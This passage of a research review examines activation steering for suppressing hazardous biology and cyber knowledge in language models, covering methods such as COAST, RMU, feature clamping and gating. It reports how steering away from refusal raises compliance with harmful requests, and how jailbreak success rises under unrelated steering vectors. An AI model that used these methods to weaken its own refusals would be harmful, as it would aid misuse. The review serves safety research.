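Plain addition ignores Σ, so it is guaranteed to be the best choice only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that activations spread equally in all directions. Damage then depends only on how far the activation moves, and the smallest move that produces a given effect is along the target direction. Real activations spread much more in some directions than in others, so a larger move in a different direction can do less damage.

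The following two-dimensional example omits the condition on length for simplicity. Let Σ = diag(4, 1), so that a change along the first axis causes four times as much disturbance as an equal change along the second. The target direction is v = (1, 1)/√2, and the required effect is v · δ = 1.

Plain addition uses δ = v, or about (0.71, 0.71). The damage is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The best change follows from minimising δᵀΣδ under the constraint:

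δ = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v) ≈ (0.28, 1.13)

The damage from the second change is 4 × 0.08 + 1 × 1.28 = 1.6, which is 36% less than from the first. Both changes have the same effect on the target, since (0.28 + 1.13)/√2 is also 1. The second moves the activation farther, by 1.17 instead of 1, but mostly along the axis where movement does less damage. No change with the same effect can do less damage than the minimum of 1/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is also 1.6 here. This minimum stays above zero as long as ordinary activations extend at least a little in every direction.

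*AlphaSteer* (2025) gets closer to zero disturbance by making the edit depend on the input. It aims to make models refuse harmful prompts, which is a behaviour rather than a capability. It adds λΔh to the activation h, where Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength, and constrains Δ so that Δh is zero for the activations of a sample of harmless prompts. Harmless prompts then pass through nearly unchanged. A harmful prompt's activation changes only to the extent that it lies outside the space spanned by the harmless ones. To suppress virology this way without affecting microbiology, a developer would need a layer where hazardous requests use directions that microbiology does not.

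### Experiments on refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method, COAST, on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models away from refusing, which is again a behaviour rather than a capability, and measured how often the models complied with harmful instructions. They checked for collateral damage with six 100-question tests on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They estimated Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text for each place they edited the model.

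At the same rate of compliance with harmful instructions, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, for example, plain addition reduced performance by 10–20% when it made the model comply with 30–40% of those instructions. COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%.

These results support Σ less strongly than they appear to. Unlike plain addition, COAST also preserves the activation's length and makes smaller changes at tokens where the target component is weak. Nguyen and colleagues tested Slerp, a simple rotation towards the target that shares both features but penalises changes in all directions equally. The two methods' average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points on each of the four models, and Slerp was slightly ahead on two. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to have come from something other than Σ. A fuller search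 might widen the gap, since the experiments used a single optimisation step per edit, whereas the proof that COAST finds the best point assumes a continuous search that runs to completion.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation (r below −0.9) between damage and accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But their data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering tends to raise the damage and lower the accuracy. The distance the activation moved might have correlated with accuracy just as well. A better test would compare edits of equal length in different directions.

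### A separable safety cost

Steering can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers, even when the steering vector is unrelated to safety. Earlier research found that the problem grows with the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction, although in broader experiments cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector helped only modestly, and they trained a better direction to remove.

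They start with a random direction r̂ of length one, subtract it from the steering vector v, and restore the original length:

v* = v − (r̂ · v) r̂, rescaled to the length of v

Training then adjusts r̂ so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered model to begin a refusal on harmful prompts. The model's outputs on prompts about the steered behaviour must stay close to those under the original vector, and refusals of harmless prompts must not increase. Whenever the current r̂ violates either constraint, the procedure raises that constraint's weight. Training used 1,844 harmful prompts and took about 90 minutes on one GPU for each of the smaller models' vectors.

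Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at α = 1, across these three behaviours and seven attack scenarios. Three of the scenarios used attacks absent from training.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
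|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept on average 105% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety is largely separable from the steering effect and lies mostly in one direction. Removing more than one direction did not help overall. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered attack success slightly further but more than halved the steering effect, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one.

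The direction has to be learned separately for each vector. The directions learned for different behaviours had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. Some large failures also remained. With the corrigibility vector on Llama at α = 1.5, one type of attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than on the unsteered model. The separation also depends on the constraints. Without the one on false refusals, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 13.2 points in a test on Llama.

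On the two Qwen models, attack success fell below the level without steering, so the correction did more than undo damage. Subtracting a direction can also add a new component. If v = (1, 0) and r̂ = (0.6, −0.8), subtracting v's component along r̂ gives (0.64, 0.48) before rescaling. If the second axis represented refusal, the subtraction would have added refusal to a vector that had none. But reversing the sign of α should turn that push towards refusal into a push away from it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors lowered attack success at both α = 1 and α = −1 in five of the seven scenarios, which a purely linear account cannot explain.

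The correction also did little to preserve general capabilities, which are closer to the adjacent skills that runtime suppression puts at risk. The corrigibility vector lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 6.8 points before the correction and 6.7 after it. Applying the self-awareness vector in reverse lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the factual questions of TriviaQA by 9.5 points before the correction and 7.9 after it. This is unsurprising, since the training was not set up to protect these skills. A developer could add examples of an adjacent skill as a further constraint, but Li and Kasneci did not try this. It would also be harder, because it means separating two related bodies of knowledge.

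### Nonlinear effects

The damage formula covers one layer at a time, and later layers transform the edited activation in nonlinear ways. *The Geometry of Refusal* shows the effect of this with two refusal directions at right angles. Projecting out either one left the reading of the other unchanged at that point in the network but weakened it in later layers. The researchers then trained directions to barely affect each other at any layer, and found several. Directions can therefore be independent, but the angle between them is not enough to show that they are.

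Activations also tend to lie near curved surfaces, and a straight push can carry them off the surface. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve, moving the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight steering reached the right mean but made the predicted spread much too wide. Steering along the curve that the activations naturally follow kept the spread close to 100. In tests on artificial data in *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight steering failed badly once the curvature passed a certain level, and at a given curvature its disadvantage grew with the steering strength. This is a problem for suppressing capabilities, which may need strong steering.

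*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) treats ordinary steering as the special case that assumes flat space. It takes ordinary steering's off-target effects as evidence against that assumption, not against steering in general. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this view. It derives one geometry from a model's activations and another from the model's outputs, and finds that the two resemble each other much more than either resembles flat space.

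Σ is a partial correction, because it penalizes movement in some directions more than others but applies the same penalties everywhere in the space. Methods that follow the curve also let the penalties vary across the space, but they have to estimate the surface from samples. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* acknowledges that language model activations probably violate the standard assumptions behind these estimates.

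### Rare but severe damage

Minimising average damage can hide a serious loss in one skill. Suppose a model has 100 equally weighted skills. An edit that shifts each skill's reading by 0.3 has an average squared change of 0.09. An edit that shifts one reading by 3 and leaves the other 99 alone has the same average, but it may ruin a skill that some users depend on.

Optimisation can make such a loss more likely. In the worked example, the best change moves the second axis by 1.13, compared with 0.71 for plain addition, because ordinary text makes little use of that axis. If the second axis carries a specialised skill such as vaccine design, the best change harms that skill more than plain addition does, despite its lower average damage. General web text contains little vaccine design, so a Σ estimated from it will give little weight to changes in the relevant directions.

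Nguyen and colleagues also allow a developer to estimate Σ from text about the adjacent skills, or to give chosen concepts more weight, but the developer has to know in advance which skills need protection. If the developer doesn't know, one cautious option is to minimise the worst change to any possible concept. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if those concepts are at right angles to the target, or nearly so, the solution is again the simple rotation, Slerp. The case for using Σ therefore depends on a good estimate of what the model's users need.

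### When two skills use the same knowledge

If an adjacent skill depends on exactly the target direction, no edit can suppress the target capability without disturbing that skill. Here f = v, so the unwanted change f · δ equals the required effect v · δ.

If the two directions differ slightly, an edit can in principle spare the adjacent skill, but it has to move the activation farther. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between f and v. If f · δ = 0 and v · δ = 1, then δ has length at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The linear theory is also least reliable for longer moves.

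Virology probably shares much of its knowledge with harmless related fields. For example, how a virus enters a cell matters both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone trying to make a pathogen more infectious. If the model represents that knowledge once and uses it for both purposes, suppressing the harmful use also weakens the harmless one. A developer could suppress only the knowledge specific to the hazard, such as the steps for making a virus more transmissible, and accept that the shared background remains available. Training the model from the start to keep hazardous knowledge in a separate module might reduce the overlap.

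## Experiments that suppress hazardous knowledge through activations

In theory, some collateral damage is likely, but experiments are needed to measure it. A few studies have edited models' activations to make the models worse at answering questions about hazardous biology or cybersecurity, then tested what else the models lost. These studies target knowledge, which is part of a capability, rather than behaviour. In models of about 2 billion parameters, the best methods bring scores on hazardous questions close to chance while lowering scores on general tests only slightly. But researchers have rarely tested the harmless skills closest to the target, where methods that edit the weights have caused some of their largest losses.

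### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Nearly all of these studies measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its creators wanted a public test that would not itself help anyone build a weapon, so specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to or is close to the dangerous material, such as methods for reconstructing viruses or the use of common hacking tools. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

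Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions are a fair stand-in for more sensitive material. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The same paper introduced RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which became the usual baseline. RMU permanently retrains a few layers, so it is not runtime suppression, but its training goal concerns activations. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, training minimises a sum of two terms:

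E‖h′(x_f) − cu‖² + β E‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here h is the original model's activation at one layer, h′ is the retrained model's, x_f is text to forget and x_r is text to retain. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, a random direction u multiplied by a large number c. The second term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

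An early release of the WMDP paper used a similar method called CUT, whose training target was a steering vector rather than a random direction. The vector was the difference between a model's activations when told that it was a novice at a subject and when told that it was an expert.

CUT lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The model's average on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format with 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell steeply.

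The retained text was Wikipedia articles, which did little to help the model distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing text for this purpose, but they found that CUT worked better without it, because training on text so close to the target partly restored the knowledge that CUT was meant to remove.

### Clamping biology features

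Farrell and colleagues attempted the same task at run time by clamping sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, then chose the remaining features that were most often active on text about bioweapons.

They first examined a feature that responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. They tested it on a WMDP question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The unmodified model chose the right answer, A, with more than 99% probability, and setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. When the feature was set to between −10 and −15, the model began to favour C, and by about −20 it chose C with more than 99% probability. Its performance on unrelated MMLU questions had not dropped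 even at −30.

Setting the feature to zero may have been ineffective because the edit was too small. The feature's highest recorded value was about 11, so zeroing it moves the activation by at most about 11 units along the feature's direction, while clamping it to −20 can move it by almost 31. The model can probably also recover the topic from other features, which zeroing doesn't change. Negative clamping removes the feature's information and also pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction.

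The clamped model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the relevant knowledge would be unsure. When Farrell and colleagues put the four options in all 24 possible orders, the clamped model was right in 5 of them, compared with about 6 expected from guessing. On other questions and with other features, it was wrong in anywhere from 2 to 24 of the orders.

Clamping several features at once suppressed a wider range of topics. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 features damaged the model's predictions on ordinary web text less than clamping 20 or 50. At similar WMDP scores, clamping harmed those predictions less than RMU did but lowered MMLU scores more. Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve.

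Khoriaty and colleagues changed both the choice of features and the trigger. They compared hazardous biology with harmless biology instead of Wikipedia, which should give features more specific to the hazard. Their first method, Clamp Prime, set five features to −300 whenever they rose slightly above zero. Their second, Refusal Clamp, set one other feature to −500 when any of ten features exceeded 0.05. An automatic labelling system had associated the feature it set with refusal.

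The table gives the best result found for each method on Gemma 2 2B. The last two columns subtract the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) | Hazardous knowledge kept (%) | General knowledge kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 19 | 100 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 14 | 93 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 6 | 88 |

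Khoriaty and colleagues report that their methods keep more harmless knowledge than the original clamping did, though RMU kept the most. Their overall score multiplies the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge lost. Refusal Clamp scored slightly higher than RMU, at 0.823 against 0.807. A developer who gives harmless users' needs more weight than they have in this score would prefer RMU.

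It is hard to explain why Refusal Clamp works. If the refusal feature is labeled correctly, setting it to a large negative value should make the model less inclined to refuse. The version of Gemma tested also had no training as a chat assistant, so it had not learned to refuse that way. A simpler explanation is that such a large edit disrupts the model whenever the topic is biology. In a small attack test on one question, both the Refusal Clamp model and the RMU model produced gibberish.

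### Deciding when to intervene

Clamping a feature wherever it appears also affects harmless texts that mention the topic in passing. To avoid this, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate that computes the share of a request's tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the selected features on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The usual threshold was the 95th percentile of the shares measured on Wikipedia text, so about one harmless passage in twenty would still trigger the clamp.

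One experiment tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in every order of the answer options, so the unmodified model scores 100%. Each method used the settings that lowered this score most while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on a set of MMLU questions. The gated method lowered the score to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' clamping. The 99% requirement favours a gated method, and RMU might have reached a lower score under a looser requirement.

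In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues clamped the same features with and without the gate to isolate its effect. Without the gate, clamping strengths above 100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU scores. With it, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% of the original, and WMDP scores fell about as far or further.

Steering vectors also depend on a gate. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) sort the text to be forgotten into clusters and store the average activation for each. A small separate model compares the request with the clusters. If any match closely enough, the method averages their stored activations and projects out the average activation on text to be retained. It then rescales the result to a typical activation length, subtracts α times that vector from the activation, and restores the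 activation's original length. The best layer was in the first quarter of the network, earlier than the middle layers researchers usually choose for steering behaviour. Turani and colleagues suggest that models encode facts about particular people or things in earlier layers than more abstract properties.

The main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. On three Llama models, the gated method kept usefulness on other material within 0.01 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying a single vector to every request instead reduced usefulness to zero on the smallest model. On WMDP, the paper reports that the gated method suppresses the target knowledge without breaking the model.

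TOFU also lets us compare the steered model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. At 1 billion parameters, the steered model passed a statistical test of similarity when it had to forget 1% of the authors (p = 0.77), but failed when it had to forget 5% (p = 0.0014). Steering can therefore imitate ignorance of a few facts, but this experiment gives less reason to expect the same for a whole subject.

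These results suggest that the gate is essential. But as with Fable 5's programming scores, a good score on general tests may mean only that the gate rarely opened.

### Cybersecurity, coding and chemistry

Evidence outside biology is more limited. In cybersecurity, Muhamed and colleagues' gated clamping again outperformed RMU, but the test used only 275 of WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made the earliest attempt to steer a model away from a whole skill, in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They averaged the activations of Llama 2 7B on 5,000 samples of code and 5,000 samples of ordinary text, then steered the model away from the first average and towards the second. They measured coding skill by how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct. A 10% relative loss on code came with a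 3% loss on text. At one layer, a 40% loss on code came with a 20% loss on text, so the loss on text for each point lost on code rose from 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Steering against Python alone gave similar results, although van der Weij and colleagues had expected a narrower skill to be easier to isolate. An existing method that permanently prunes parts of the network was substantially more effective than steering. Next-token prediction is also a weak measure of programming ability. A model could lose 10% on it by getting variable names and comments wrong and still write programs that run, or a single wrong token could break a program.

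Later work on code has mostly steered behaviour. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used 50 code samples to build a vector that moves a model towards or away from writing secure code. A model steered to write insecure code may still have the ability to write secure code, so the result does not show that steering can lower coding skill.

No published study appears to have tested steering as a way to suppress hazardous knowledge of chemistry. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities. There also seems to be no published test of steering on the kind of skill Anthropic targeted in Fable 5, such as designing and debugging a training run for a large language model.

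### Harmless knowledge near the target

The test questions in these studies miss much of the likely damage. Farrell and colleagues measured side effects on US history, geography, computer science and human aging, and Khoriaty and colleagues averaged scores across the same four subjects. Neither study reports a separate score for ordinary biology, although the feature in the bat experiment concerns evolution and natural selection, which are central to biology.

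Muhamed and colleagues also used these subjects when they suppressed biology. When they suppressed cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology. In each case they left out the subject closest to the target. This omission matters for another of their experiments, in which they selected features just by searching an online catalogue for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", and still outperformed RMU. A method that suppressed all of biology could do well on the biology test, since none of the questions used to check for damage are about biology.

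The labels on the features that Khoriaty and colleagues chose suggest that their methods could interfere with ordinary medical questions. Clamp Prime's five features include ones for mentions of the coronavirus pandemic, factors in the spread of disease, and respiratory conditions and their treatment. Refusal Clamp also responds to a feature about mental health during the pandemic. A doctor's question about pneumonia could plausibly trigger either method. Automatic labels can be wrong, so someone would have to test this on real medical questions.

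*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of neighbouring knowledge. The method trains an adapter that suppresses selected sparse autoencoder features on hazardous text and preserves the model's activations on harmless text from the same field. It is meant to make a lasting change to the model, so it is not runtime suppression, but it tests whether features can separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model graded fluency from 0 to 2 on prompts about both ordinary and hazardous biology.

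| Model | WMDP biology (%) | School and college biology (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

RMU lowered the model's score in ordinary biology by 9 points but its overall MMLU score by less than 2, so most of the harm doesn't show in the overall average. CRISP suppressed the target further and lowered the ordinary biology score by less than 3 points, which is encouraging for methods that use features. But fluency fell by more than a third, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. A student who asks for an explanation of genetics might get worse text from a model that still answers multiple-choice questions correctly.

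In cybersecurity, CRISP lowered the hazardous-knowledge score from 41.0% to 29.4% and the score on school and college computer science from 54% to 53%. But computer science is fairly distantly related to cybersecurity. The steep loss that Li and colleagues found was in computer security, which Ashuach and colleagues did not score separately.

The features themselves also showed signs of entanglement. On Gemma 2 2B, one feature that CRISP suppressed had a label about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication. Another had a label about financial crises but was active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing these features could affect the model's answers about gardening or economics, which a test of biological side effects would probably not cover.

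One experiment suggests that a gate can separate closely related material if the developer has examples of both what to suppress and what to keep. Muhamed and colleagues trained a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to suppress its knowledge of them without harming its knowledge of a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The score on the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The task was to recall particular texts, so the gate may have relied on differences in style as well as content. Style might be less useful for separating hazardous from harmless virology, since both can appear in similar scientific prose.

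### Lost knowledge or disrupted answers

A WMDP score can also fall for reasons other than lost knowledge, and multiple-choice tests make those reasons hard to detect. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. They also took the 172 questions that one Gemma model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, and showed it the options without the question. The model still chose correctly in every ordering for 39 of them (23%). An intervention could lower the score on such questions by disrupting how the model chooses between options, without affecting its knowledge of biology.

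Researchers use MMLU partly to check that the model can still handle the multiple-choice format. But a gate or a biology feature usually stays inactive on history questions, so MMLU does not test how the model handles the format while the intervention is running. Harmless biology questions that trigger the intervention would be a much better control.

Another control is to push the activations in an irrelevant direction. Farrell and colleagues intervened when the biology features were active, but clamped randomly chosen features instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed hazardous knowledge far less than clamping the biology features did and damaged ordinary text more, so the particular directions mattered. On the older Gemma model, random features worked just as well. There, the biology features seem to have served mainly to detect when to intervene, and any sufficiently strong disturbance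 would have lowered the score.

*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a variant of RMU, which changes the weights. Pushing Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text in a random direction lowered its WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and pushing them in a direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2%. The choice of direction affected the side effects more than the WMDP score. The truthfulness direction improved the model's answers on a test of common misconceptions, while a direction from negative to positive sentiment lowered its accuracy in classifying negative film reviews from 82.5% to 43.9%. Suppressing a capability can thus introduce a bias in an unrelated task, which a developer who looked only at WMDP and MMLU would miss.

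Turani and colleagues tried to test whether steering suppresses knowledge or only makes the model withhold answers. They kept their gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. On the 1% TOFU task, their forgetting score, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answers, was 0.13 with the instruction and 0.68 with steering. Steering therefore did more than make the model withhold answers. With steering, the model's answers still overlapped considerably with the true ones, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 with the instruction.

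None of the run-time experiments tested a long task, such as planning a laboratory procedure or finding and exploiting a flaw in a large program. A partial loss of knowledge might matter more on such tasks because errors accumulate over many steps, or it might matter less because the model has more chances to correct mistakes and look up missing information.

The models were also small, and some had little hazardous knowledge to suppress. Gemma 2 2B scored 33.9% on the cybersecurity questions that Ashuach and colleagues used, 9 points above guessing. The largest model in any of these studies was Yi-34B, and Li and colleagues changed its weights with CUT instead of steering it. CUT lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by 3.9 points, compared with 1.5 for Zephyr-7B, and Yi-34B's WMDP scores after CUT were slightly higher than Zephyr-7B's.

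## Experiments that measure what else steering changes

The experiments on hazardous knowledge checked for damage in only a few areas. Studies of steering behaviours have searched more widely and found that side effects are common. A vector meant for one behaviour often changes dozens of others, and it can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the intended behaviour is unrelated to safety. A few of these studies also measured skills and found losses, which makes them the most relevant evidence of what else suppressing a capability might damage.

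### Building a cross-effect matrix

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) carried out the widest search. They listed 67 behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) with one vector at a time and measured all 67 behaviours each time.

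Ong and colleagues tested each vector on 96 prompts of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests that look borderline harmful. They varied the prompts because a behaviour appears only when the prompt calls for it; harmless factual questions, for example, wouldn't show how readily a model refuses. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, all within a range where the text stayed coherent. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. This required about 128,000 answers per model.

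For each prompt p, they fitted a straight line through the scores for behaviour j at the different strengths of vector i. The slope of that line, β, says how fast the behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. Averaging the slopes over the P = 96 prompts gives one entry of the cross-effect matrix:

M_ij = (1/P) Σ β_ijp

Each row is a steered behaviour and each column a measured one. Since some vectors tolerate stronger steering than others, Ong and colleagues multiply each entry by w_i, the width of the vector's usable range, to get the total change in score:

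Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

For example, if a vector's usable range runs from α = −0.02 to α = 0.02 and a behaviour's score rises by 10 points per unit of α, the score rises by 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points across that range.

Ong and colleagues counted an entry as a side effect only if its average slope was large relative to the variation between prompts, after correcting for testing thousands of entries at once. They also discarded the rows for vectors that failed to change their own target, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

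Between 33% and 50% of the remaining pairs were significantly coupled, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale of 1 to 4, but some were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations raised the score for initiative (volunteering help that the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. Steering initiative on the same model changed 36 other behaviours, whereas steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

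A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Some vectors make the model elaborate more, which raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and lowers brevity, and others do the reverse. Many of the side effects are therefore parts of the same change. But about half of the significant effects stay mostly intact when the researchers subtract this pattern, and most of the effects on safety behaviours in the Gemma models do too.

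The scores come from a language model, which limits their precision. A second judge from another model family ranked answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), but agreement with a human rater was weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the agreed standard on only four. The scores also mostly describe how a model answers, such as whether it explains its code, and not whether the code works.

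### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring a full matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict its entries from the unsteered model. Their forecast has two parts, both fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers. The first is a probe r_j for each behaviour, a direction that predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the edit. The second is a matrix W that predicts this later activation from the activation at the layer where the edit takes place. The forecast is

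M̂_ij = r_j · (W v_i)

W v_i estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer. The forecast is that empathy will rise if this estimate points in the same direction as the empathy probe and fall if it points in the opposite direction.

To test the method, they held out one behaviour at a time and flagged the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked largest. The forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of the flagged cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity between two steering vectors was right in 66–75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference between it and the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks a vector's side effects better overall and covers behaviours with no working steering vector of their own.

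The forecast also misses most of the large effects. It flagged only 18–23% of the effects that turned out to be in the top tenth, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of these. The size of an effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured, since some behaviours shift under almost any vector. A developer who already knows which behaviours are sensitive can find the largest effects more reliably than the forecast can. The forecast is therefore better suited to choosing what to test than to replacing the tests.

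### Which behaviours move most

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, compared five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported) or away from social bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

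entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

The sum runs over the n datasets outside the steering target, and y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering. Squaring makes a rise count as much as a fall, so the result measures change rather than harm. It also doesn't show how the change is spread across datasets. With 16 datasets, an entanglement of 10 could mean that every score moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 and the rest did not change.

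Whatever behaviour the steering targeted, the largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, and in judgement on moral and political questions. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in all cases. The direction of a change was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B choose left-leaning political statements more often and made Llama-3.1-8B choose right-leaning ones more often. Models that became willing to answer harmful requests did not always become more toxic or less moral. Llama did, but Qwen-2.5-7B barely changed.

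Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit the side effects. The first, which they used by default, was to discard any vector that changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts too much. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was a gate that applied the vector only to requests resembling the target. It generally reduced entanglement while keeping the steering effective, but steering Llama against one kind of hallucination still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias look much like the ordinary prompts the researchers used to set its threshold, so it applied the vector too often.

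### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method is specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this into three requirements:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: the model keeps the properties most closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related properties under unusual or adversarial conditions.

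Goyal and Daumé's main example is overrefusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer such requests, and the related property to protect is its refusal of harmful ones. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreak prompts.

The experiments covered five methods on four models. The table shows results before and after steering with difference-of-means vectors. A separate safety model graded the answers for the two safety columns, where 100 is the safest score.

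| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The last column of results shows a substantial loss on every model, though a developer who looked only at the first three would probably approve most of these vectors. On Llama 8B, the five methods lowered the score with jailbreaks by 19 to 30 points from 55, a relative loss of roughly 35–55%. One of the five was designed to leave true refusal alone, and Goyal and Daumé had added examples of correct refusals to the training data for the other four. Leaving those examples out made little difference.

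They suggest that when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the request's activation ends up close to those of harmless requests. A vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would then also encourage it to answer the disguised one. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the activations, which is suggestive but leaves out most of the dimensions.

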